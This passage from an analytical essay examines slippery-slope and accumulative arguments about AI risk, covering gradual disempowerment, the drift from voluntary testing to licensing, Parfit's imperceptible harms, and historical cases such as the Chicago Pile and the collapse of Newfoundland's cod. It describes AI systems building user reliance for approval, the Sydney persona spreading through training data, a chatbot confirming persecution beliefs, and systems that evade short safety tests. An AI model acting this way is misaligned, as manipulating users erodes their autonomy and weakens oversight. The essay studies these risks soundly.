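They recommend such charts to journalists and policymakers as an accurate way to make people take notice. But a chart that makes people see a sudden shift where there was none has misled them, even if it leaves out no inconvenient data. A chart of which AI models have passed a particular hacking test can mislead in the same way. Showing both kinds of chart would get people's attention without leaving them with a false impression.

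### From delegating tasks to delegating government

In November 2026, AI companies quarreled publicly over a slippery slope argument. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Critics said that surrendering decisions this way would put people on a slippery slope to forfeiting free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

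Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. In one of them, from February, he said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided less well.

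The critics' argument, in what is probably its strongest form, goes like this:

1. People let AI systems carry out particular tasks because the systems do them better.
2. This makes people more willing to hand over further decisions, or less able to refuse.
3. The decisions they hand over will eventually include those that make up government.
4. Therefore people should be reluctant to hand over the earlier tasks.

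Amodei's distinction is a good answer to the claim that the two ends don't differ in principle. If better results were the only reason to let AI drive, the same reason would apply to government as soon as AI governed better. But Amodei adds that people are entitled to govern themselves even when an autocrat would be more efficient. That consideration doesn't carry over to driving, because nobody has a comparable right to drive badly.

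It is a weaker answer to premise 2 because, as Volokh points out, other people may not draw the line where it belongs. Some jobs also fall on both sides of the line. An AI system that decides claims for disability benefit from start to finish both completes a task and exercises the power of the state. If there is a slide towards government by AI, it will probably happen through jobs like this one.

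Several of Volokh's mechanisms could operate there. An office that has replaced its caseworkers can automate the next decision cheaply but, like the company that replaced its bookkeepers, can't easily go back. Citizens who have had good experiences with automated decisions may stop asking for a human one, and no single automated form is worth a protest. But people can evidently stop partway when the next step is a different kind of decision, since autopilots have flown airliners for decades and no one has proposed that they run the aviation authority.

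A slippery slope argument also depends on whether refusing the first step would make the later ones less likely. Banning self-driving cars would probably do little to stop governments from automating benefit claims, since they have their own reasons to do it. So this slope is a weak argument against self-driving cars. Mills reports that supporters of delegation use these cars as their main example.

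The slippery slope argument is better when applied to AI research. Systems that build their successors with little supervision could improve faster than people can adapt, which would make every later handover harder to refuse. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's codebase in September. Amodei's proposal for a legal limit on self-improvement shows that he accepts this concern.

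The two sides therefore disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Castro observes that his position resembles Amodei's. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. If he is right, they warn against a full handover while taking the same early steps toward it.

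A more philosophical objection, which Jefferson takes from Thomas Douglas, is that if future people come to accept something, their acceptance is some evidence that it is acceptable. Many people once feared that ending slavery would lead to interracial marriage, and their descendants were right not to mind. Likewise, people who one day accept government by AI might do so because they have seen it work well. But their acceptance would be poor evidence if they accepted it because they depended on the AI systems or had been persuaded by them.

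### From voluntary testing to licensing

People who distrust regulation also make a slippery slope argument. They worry that if AI companies voluntarily let the government test their models, the companies will end up needing its permission to release them.

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

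*Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (Volokh, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2022) describes a mechanism that fits this worry. Some people would rather keep marijuana legal, but once it is banned, they would rather enforce the law strictly than see people ignore it. Corner and colleagues make a similar point about voluntary identity cards in Britain, which could lead to compulsory ones because some voters would dislike a costly half-measure even more than compulsory cards.

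The same thing could happen with AI testing. Suppose that voters fall into three equal groups with the following preferences.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules for all, or none | No testing | Licensing | Voluntary testing |
| Moderates | Voluntary testing | No testing | Licensing |
| Strict regulators | Licensing | Voluntary testing | No testing |

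In a vote between no testing and licensing, two-thirds of voters reject licensing. In a vote between no testing and voluntary testing, the moderates and the strict regulators choose voluntary testing. Once that is in place, a proposal to replace it with licensing also wins by two to one, because the group that most wanted no testing would rather bind every company than only the willing ones. The moderates supported the first step and now have the outcome they like least, although nobody has changed their mind.

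Two-thirds of these voters would still prefer no testing to licensing, so the slide lasts only if nobody can reopen the original question. In practice, a new agency and the companies that have already paid for licences might prevent a vote on repeal.

The events of 2026 are weak evidence that this slope exists. Export controls are a separate power, which the government could have used against Anthropic without any voluntary framework. The order and the withdrawal also came within the same month, which left little time for attitudes to change or for testers to make licensing cheaper. Showing that voluntary testing led to compulsion would require evidence that officials relied on the framework's tests or staff when they decided to restrict a model. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not release information about the framework ("Trump Administration Refuses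 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework").

Voluntary testing could make formal licensing less likely if it reassures legislators who would otherwise demand a law. If it instead makes licensing more likely, people who favor licensing can count that as another benefit of starting with voluntary tests.

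## Small losses that add up to a catastrophe

On a slippery slope, each step makes the next more likely. Small losses can also add up when no step affects any other, and then everyone involved can say their own part was too small to matter.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) includes among several common mistakes in moral arithmetic the belief that an act cannot be wrong because of effects nobody can notice. In his most famous example, each of a thousand torturers originally had one victim and turned that victim's switch a thousand times, which caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects could never make an act wrong, these torturers would be doing nothing wrong.

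The same holds for benefits. Suppose a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand thirsty men share the contents. Once the men have a tenth of a pint each, none of them could notice the extra thousandth of a pint from one more donor, but each donor clearly ought to pour.

Parfit recognised the heap puzzle here. Anyone who thinks that thirst can't become less painful unless the sufferer notices must conclude, by adding one donor's contribution at a time, that a whole pint relieves it no more than a tenth of a pint does. He therefore accepted that harms and benefits can be imperceptible. He thought someone could mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell the difference.

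Parfit also warned against ignoring small chances, which can add up even when each one seems negligible. If a reactor part has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, 100 reactors with 1,000 such parts each would run that risk a million times in ten days. On average, they would have a catastrophe every ten days.

### Whether one press makes a difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects that pain is bad because of how it feels, so a change that nobody can feel is not a harm. But he denies that the torturers' excuse works, because he thinks the case as described is impossible. If a victim were asked "Are you in pain?" at every setting of the switch, the answer would be "no" at 0 and "yes" at 1,000. It must change somewhere in between, and the press that changes it makes a difference the victim can feel. Since no torturer knows which press that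 is, each one risks causing a noticeable harm. Kagan applies the same reasoning to shopping. If a shop orders 25 more chickens for every 25 it sells, each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so each purchase adds an average of one chicken to the shop's orders.

Julia Nefsky has written a series of papers on what she calls, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), the problem of collective impact. According to Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, Nefsky replied to Kagan that his reasoning relies on doubtful claims about how reliably people report their experiences, or on disputed views about vagueness. Victims might give different answers at two settings that feel the same to them. Mattias Gunnemyr similarly points out that there can be a threshold the victim doesn't perceive.

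Elga avoids this dispute with a lottery. Suppose a fair wheel with 1,000 numbers decides which setting a victim gets. Under plan A the numbers stand for settings 0 to 999, and under plan B each number stands for one setting higher, from 1 to 1,000. If no single step makes the victim worse off, then plan B can't leave the victim worse off than plan A, whatever number comes up. But plan B is clearly worse, because the only real difference is that it replaces a chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort. So either some step does make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off. The torturers' excuse fails in both cases, and Elga shows this without a theory of vagueness.

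So "too small to matter" fails as a general rule, but that doesn't mean small effects always add up to a large one. In Parfit's example, the pain builds up because nobody ever turns a switch back, which Parfit could simply stipulate. Someone who predicts that small losses to AI will end in catastrophe has to argue that those losses won't be reversed.

### Disruptions that weaken society

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks that people who worry about AI catastrophes concentrate too much on "decisive" events, such as a superintelligence seizing control. She describes an "accumulative" route to the same end:

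1. AI causes many disruptions that society can survive, such as fraud, mass surveillance and lost jobs.
2. These disruptions make one another worse and leave institutions less able to recover.
3. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have withstood sets off a chain of failures.
4. Society never recovers from them.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have ruined public debate, and internet-connected household devices give attackers an easy way in. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

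Premises 2 and 3 are plausible because this kind of damage can stay hidden until there is a crisis. Suppose a hospital has 20 spare beds and closes one every year. In a normal year, nobody would miss any of the first nine beds it closes. But if a flu outbreak requires 12 extra beds, the hospital can cope after eight closures and has to turn someone away after the ninth.

Premise 4 is much harder to support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that the world can't recover, and the same connections also carried vaccines between countries.

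Even without premise 4, Kasirzadeh's account weakens a familiar division in the AI debate. Campaigners against surveillance and discrimination often see talk of extinction as a distraction, while people who fear extinction often see those harms as a separate, lesser problem. If the harms add up as she describes, reducing them also makes an extreme catastrophe less likely.

### Influence lost without a crisis

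Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss that could happen without any collapse, while the economy was booming. Their argument, somewhat condensed, has five premises:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. Competition rewards organisations that replace people with AI.
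3. As these institutions come to depend less on people, people lose influence over them.
4. When people lose influence in one area, they tend to lose it in the others too.
5. After some point, people can't win their influence back.
6. Therefore people could lose their influence permanently, and perhaps even the means to survive.

Premises 2 to 5 are causal claims. Each could hold in some countries or industries and fail in others, and evidence can count for or against it. The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

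Kulveit and colleagues begin their economic argument with the fact that American workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and businesses would sell to whoever received it. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably while a growing part of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

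Culture has so far had a built-in limit on harm, because ideas needed people to spread them. A belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep such a belief going without human followers. AI systems have already passed on a pattern of their own on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training material for later models, and other companies' models will now take on the character after a few lines of prompting.

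Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil depend on their citizens less, and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that gets most of its money by taxing AI companies to behave similarly.

The oil example supports premise 3 only as a tendency. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. Retired people also fit the premise poorly, since they do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still depends on most of its citizens, and that pensioners benefit from rights that states granted when they needed nearly everyone. Nobody has seen a state that needed none of its people, so the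 evidence can only be indirect.

Premise 2 is convincing where AI does the job better or more cheaply. A national law could restrain companies, but countries compete too, and a country that held back might fall behind. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

One objection to premise 4 is that institutions can keep one another in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so the policy would protect their economic position by weakening their political one. That is a real drawback, but voters would be much harder to ignore if they also had an income.

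The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing over even a great many decisions does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to overrule the systems, something to replace them with, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains, and evidence for one stage of such an argument is not automatically evidence for the next. Hysteresis, which makes a change hard to undo, could prevent recovery in some areas, such as when nobody remembers how to do a job, but the argument requires it to do so in nearly all the important ones.

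### Loss and recovery

The effect of small yearly losses depends heavily on whether people win anything back. Suppose that people make all the important decisions today, and that each year they lose 3 percent of those they still make. If they never win any back, after 50 years they make 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 percent, of the decisions, and their share keeps falling towards zero.

Now suppose that each year they also recover a fraction *r* of the decisions they have lost. If *s* is their current share, next year's share is

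s − 0.03s + r(1 − s).

The share stops changing once the yearly loss, 0.03s, equals the yearly recovery, r(1 − s). That happens when s = r/(r + 0.03).

| Recovered each year | Share after 50 years | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 1% | 35% | 25% |
| 3% | 52% | 50% |
| 6% | 67% | 67% |

The last column depends on how fast people recover decisions relative to how fast they lose them, not on the size of the steps. If people lost only 0.3 percent a year and recovered 0.1 percent, they would still end up with 25 percent of decisions, though it would take about ten times as long. If they lost 12 percent a year and recovered 24 percent, they would keep 67 percent in the long run.

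Two people could therefore agree about every handover so far and still reasonably disagree about how things will end. Knowing only that each year brings a small loss is not enough to predict either disaster or safety.

The share of decisions people make is also a crude measure of their influence. The owner of a large company makes very few of its decisions but can dismiss the managers who make the rest. People who kept only 25 percent of decisions, including whether to shut down an AI system, might be safer than people who kept 67 percent but could not make that one.

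### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues both leave out recovery. He objects that their feedback loops only make things worse, as if people would watch themselves lose control and do nothing. History suggests that people would resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. According to the psychological theory of reactance, people who feel that a freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it.

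Jedlička expects some of this resistance to come early. People already argue and organise over AI that doesn't exist yet, and their reaction could become strong enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity". In the model's terms, he is saying *r* is well above zero and may rise as people see what they stand to lose.

He somewhat overstates what the two papers leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes, legal limits and protest, but doubt that these would hold. So he disagrees with them mainly about how well resistance would work.

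Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that people who have lost their leverage resist less effectively. A strike puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers, and a government worries about protesters partly because its police and soldiers might refuse to act against them. An employer with AI workers, or a government with AI security forces, would have less to fear.

We can add this to the model by making recovery proportional to the share of decisions people still hold, so people recover r × s × (1 − s) each year. The loss is still 3 percent a year.

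| Recovery rate (r) | Long-run share if resistance stays strong | Long-run share if it weakens with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0% |
| 2% | 40% | 0% |
| 4% | 57% | 25% |
| 6% | 67% | 50% |

If *r* is 3 percent or less, weakening resistance turns a partial loss into a total one. The reply raises the amount of resistance people would need, but it doesn't defeat Jedlička's objection outright, because people still keep a substantial share when *r* is higher.

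Resistance might weaken even faster, because people need allies with leverage as well as leverage of their own. Suppose they recover 0.16 × s² × (1 − s) each year. Starting from full control, their share falls to 75 percent and stays there. But if a crisis pushed it below 25 percent, it would keep falling to zero, because they would lose decisions faster than they could recover them. A shock like the blackout in Kasirzadeh's story could push a society below that threshold. A slightly faster drift could have the same result without any shock. In this version of the model, raising the annual loss from 3.9 percent to 4.1 percent reduces the share of decisions people end up with from 58 percent to zero.

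These formulas are invented, and nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles a real society, but they show why timing matters so much, which is Jedlička's best point. When American film and television writers went on strike in 2023, studios still needed them, and the writers won limits on the use of AI. A similar strike might achieve nothing once studios can manage without writers.

Jedlička acknowledges weaknesses in the historical record he cites, which is better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The Luddites had little lasting effect on the spread of machines. A failed revolt can strengthen the order it opposed, and societies that have escaped technological traps so far may just have been lucky.

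### Reliance on chatbots

People also can't resist a loss until they notice it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such losses in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using an automated tool to find those that could leave users with false beliefs, get them to adopt the chatbot's moral judgements as their own or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate beliefs about persecution. In others, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the answers word for word.

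Even the most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis. As with Parfit's reactors, a low rate can still produce many cases. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a hundred million conversations would include 50,000 severe cases.

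The study measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next, though a few users came back to say they regretted sending messages Claude had written for them. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for harm seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and it may be only that different people were submitting ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This gives some support to premise 2, because a company that trains its models to please users, or competes for them, has little incentive to discourage reliance. But many people may also like deferring to a good adviser and be content with the result.

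Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examines that incentive mathematically. His model follows a person who gets advice from an AI system and is always free to ignore it. If *e* is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, then in the next round it becomes

(1 − δ)e + η(1 − e).

Here η is how strongly the AI system's messages build reliance, and δ is how fast the person drifts back to independence. This is the same loss-and-recovery model, but it tracks the person's reliance instead of the decisions they keep. With η at 3 percent and δ at 1 percent, the person ends up following the advice 75 percent of the time and keeps 25 percent of decisions, as in the first table.

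The important difference is that the AI system influences η through what it writes. Building reliance reduces approval at first but increases it by more later, so a system rewarded for approval benefits from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the system's best strategy includes building reliance in a 16-round session but not in a 15-round one. A safety test that used only short sessions would miss this. Clearing the system's memory often enough removes the incentive, though it doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

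Oberman calls his equation a caricature. It leaves out the fact that sensible people often use advice to make their own plans. Real systems are also unlikely to find the perfect strategy or to change their behaviour at exactly the sixteenth round.

Social media offers something closer to a track record of small harms adding up. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for a mistake safety testers can make when they judge an AI's replies one at a time. Someone who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted might get a long series of sympathetic answers. Each could be acceptable, but together they could make it harder for the person to see the quarrel any other way.

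The research Li and colleagues review is mixed. People whose outraged posts won approval were more likely to express outrage later, but such feedback doesn't always escalate. In a study of adolescents, social media use went with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little or no change for the rest. In other studies, AI companions made people feel less lonely, at least for a while. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should follow users over time to find out which patterns do harm, not that repeated use is harmful in itself.

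None of this research measures how often people take decisions back from AI, the quantity that matters most in the loss-and-recovery model. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking workers' share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. Those figures would show net losses but would not separate handovers from reversals. Researchers could also count how many offices return to human caseworkers after trying AI ones, and ask managers at the other offices whether they still could. An office is evidence for premise 5 if its managers want to go back but can't find anyone who knows the work, but not if they are satisfied with the AI system and could still go back.

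## Historical cases of gradual change and new risks

Models with invented numbers can illustrate how gradual change might end badly, but historical cases are needed to show that it has. Slow changes produced something new in the cases of nuclear weapons, the Antarctic ozone hole, Newfoundland's cod and working horses. Cash machines and genetic engineering are useful comparisons because people expected cash machines to cause mass unemployment among bank tellers and genetic engineering to cause new epidemics, and neither happened as predicted.

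### The Chicago Pile

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape, and the reaction dies out. In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago built a bigger pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court, adding layers about four inches thick. According to Argonne, the laboratory that grew out of this work, it was the group's 31st experimental pile.

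Fermi's group measured the neutron activity as the pile grew. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) includes these readings.

| Layers | Neutron activity (counts per minute) | Effective radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 41 | about 850 | 98 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | No limit | – |

The activity alone gave poor warning, since it rose by about 180 between layers 15 and 29 and by 8,000 between layers 51 and 54. The ratio in the last column was much more useful, because Fermi knew from theory that it would fall to zero at the critical size, where each generation of neutrons fully replaces itself. A straight line through the readings for layers 51 and 54 reaches zero just before layer 56, and the group stopped at layer 57.

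The measurements mattered because the earlier estimates were wrong. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Builders who trusted those estimates could have crossed the threshold without knowing it. Fermi's group had already inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and any one strip was enough to prevent a sustained reaction.

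On 2 December they pulled the strips out. Each generation of neutrons was now about 1.0006 times as large as the last, and the activity doubled roughly every minute until the safety rods stopped it at half a watt. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons from splitting atoms emerges late. The threshold was sharp, but crossing it by a small margin left people time to react. Yudkowsky is right that the pile went from almost working to working in only about an hour, but the group had been tracking its approach to the threshold for much longer.

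### Whether the atomic bomb was only a bigger bomb

American bombing of Japan also grew in steps. The *United States Strategic Bombing Survey* puts the monthly bomb load at 13,800 tons in March 1945 and 42,700 tons in July. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, another of the survey's reports, compares the deadliest conventional raid with the first atomic one.

| | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 |
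|---|---|---|
| Planes | 279 | 1 |
| Square miles destroyed | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Killed and missing | 83,600 | 70,000–80,000 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 5,300 | 15,000 |

Anyone looking only at the death tolls could conclude that little had changed. The aviation writer Alexander de Seversky toured the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and, as Time reported, called the atomic bomb "just another bomb". He thought it would have done no more damage to an American city of steel and concrete than ten tons of TNT. He pointed out that concrete buildings still stood among the ruins of Hiroshima's wooden houses (Graham 1945, *De Seversky Claims Power Of Bombs Overemphasized*).

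De Seversky was right about the concrete, and the survey also found that well-built structures near the centre of the Nagasaki explosion held up surprisingly well. But it estimated that a ten-ton bomb would wreck brick buildings within 400 feet, whereas the Nagasaki bomb had wrecked them within about 6,000 feet, an area 225 times as large.

A better version of the argument is about morality. Wellerstein (2014), in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, agrees that burning cities full of civilians was already policy by August 1945. But he thinks the comparison hides how much deadlier the new weapon was. People in the path of the Hiroshima bomb were about five times as likely to die as people in the path of the Tokyo raid. People could hear hundreds of bombers coming and run for shelter, but two or three planes looked like a weather or reconnaissance flight. So the bomb was new in kind as well as more powerful,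 because it worked by a new mechanism and the warnings that had saved lives in earlier raids did not work against it.

The same dispute arose again over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort to build it. The majority called it a weapon "in a totally different category", because adding more of a cheap fuel would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. Senator Brien McMahon replied in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman* that he could see no "moral dividing line" between one big explosion and many smaller ones. He asked what the difference was if 143 atomic bombs could burn the same 1,000 square miles as one hydrogen bomb.

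This is a good objection to anyone who would approve of the 143 bombs, but it doesn't show that the two weapons are equally dangerous. When an air force has to deliver 143 bombs, its enemy has time to shoot some down and its own government has time to stop. McMahon understood this when he turned to strategy, telling Truman that the new bomb was of a "wholly new order" and could compress several times the wartime bombing of Germany into hours or days. His opponents were not entirely consistent either, since they called the weapon unique while arguing that ordinary atomic bombs would be about as good for retaliation.

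Some physicists saw the danger of nuclear weapons early. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and several Manhattan Project scientists warned of an arms race before the bombs fell. But secrecy kept the public out of the discussion, and the people of Hiroshima had no warning.

### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use in the 1930s as safe coolants for refrigerators and later as propellants in spray cans. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine levels there rose by a few percent a year, from a natural level of about 0.6 parts per billion to around 3 by the mid-1980s.

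In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Their warning led the United States and a few other countries to ban most CFC sprays. Models at the time predicted a slow loss of several percent over many decades.

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a much greater loss of ozone. Above their station at Halley Bay, October ozone had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. (At sea-level pressure, 300 units would form a layer three millimetres thick.) NASA's satellites had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors, and its scientists were still checking them.

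The models had left out the thin clouds that form in the stratosphere during the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Reactions on the surfaces of these clouds turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. When the sun returns in spring, the ozone disappears within weeks. An important step requires two chlorine-containing molecules to meet, so doubling their number makes that step about four times as fast. The emissions had no threshold, but the chemistry made their effect increase much more steeply than anyone had expected.

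Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It originally required them only to halve CFC use by the end of the century, but later amendments brought a full phase-out in rich countries by 1996. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the planet's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so the ozone hole will probably not close until the 2060s.

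Molina and Rowland therefore saw the danger in time, though not the form it would take. Their warning came eleven years before the discovery of the ozone hole, which gave chemists a head start on explaining it and companies a head start on finding substitutes for CFCs. A sceptic in 1984 would have been right that the predicted losses were small but badly wrong about what was happening over Antarctica.

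### Newfoundland's cod

People had fished for cod off Newfoundland for nearly five centuries before the stock collapsed. Factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s, and the catch of northern cod peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, then fell sharply. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, and during the 1980s the catch held fairly steady at around 250,000 tonnes a year.

The trawlers' catch stayed steady because cod gather in dense groups even when few are left, and crews had better equipment for finding them. Government scientists relied partly on the trawlers' catch rates and overestimated the stock. Inshore fishermen, who waited for the fish to come to them, caught less and complained for years.

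A fixed quota makes such an error grow. Suppose a stock increases by 20 percent a year and the government allows a catch of 240,000 tonnes because it believes there are 1.2 million tonnes of fish. If that is correct, the stock stays level. If there are really 1 million tonnes, the stock shrinks by only 4 percent in the first year, but by the tenth year too few fish are left to fill the quota.

By 1989 the scientists had recognised their mistake and recommended a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The government, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000. In July 1992, with the stock at perhaps 1 percent of its former size, the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. Unusually cold water probably made the collapse worse, though researchers still disagree about how much.

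The closure was meant to last two years, but Canada didn't reopen a small commercial fishery until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. The 1992 collapse was new in that the fish, which had recovered after earlier bad years, did not come back when people stopped catching them. The fishermen who first saw the collapse coming had no say in the quotas, and the scientists who advised on quotas saw it too late.

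### Working horses

For most of the 19th century, machines made more work for horses. Railways carried grain between cities, but horses had to haul it to the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and peaked at around 26 million in the late 1910s. By 1960 only about 3 million were left.

Engines became lighter, cheaper and more reliable over many years. American farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 3.4 million in 1950. Steam engines had taken over long-distance transport, but horses still did the ploughing and short trips. The petrol engine could do nearly all that remaining work. The economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage became too low to pay for their feed.

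Many people predicted that machines would replace horses. The magazine *The Horseless Age* began publication in 1895, about twenty years before the American horse population stopped growing. In 1910, a horse breeder could have dismissed such predictions by pointing out that the number of horses had grown alongside the use of machines for seventy years. That was accurate, but during those years machines could do only part of a horse's work.

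The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. The comparison is limited because horses could not learn new trades, own machines or vote. But it does show that machines can raise demand for a worker at one stage and remove it at the next.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The first American cash machine opened in 1969, and by 2010 there were about 400,000. In 2015 the economist James Bessen pointed out that bank tellers had not disappeared, though it had seemed obvious that they would, since handing out cash was much of their job. There were around half a million tellers in 1980 and slightly more in 2010.

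Bessen's explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run. The average city branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but banks opened 43 percent more city branches. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and other services. The staffing and branch figures alone imply a fall of about 7 percent in teller numbers (13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93), so other changes must have helped to keep the total up. One may have been a 1994 law, unrelated to cash machines, that let banks open branches across state lines.

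Then customers started banking on their phones. Unlike cash machines, which made branches cheaper to run, phones made branches less necessary, and banks began closing them. By the early 2020s the United States had about 350,000 tellers, over a third fewer than in 2010.

People often cite bank tellers as proof that automation doesn't destroy jobs, and for forty years they were a good example. Whether the original prediction of job losses failed depends on when one checks it. It was wrong about cash machines, and someone who relied on it to choose a career in 1975 would have worried for nothing. But the reassuring explanation, that banks opened more branches because each became cheaper to run, held only as long as customers wanted branches.

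### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974, Berg and other leading biologists called for a pause in the riskiest work. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume that work.

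They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. The American rules of 1976 required sealed laboratories for some experiments, required others to use bacteria weakened so that they could barely survive outside a laboratory, and banned a few. Laboratories have since carried out many millions of such experiments, and nobody knows of an epidemic caused by one.

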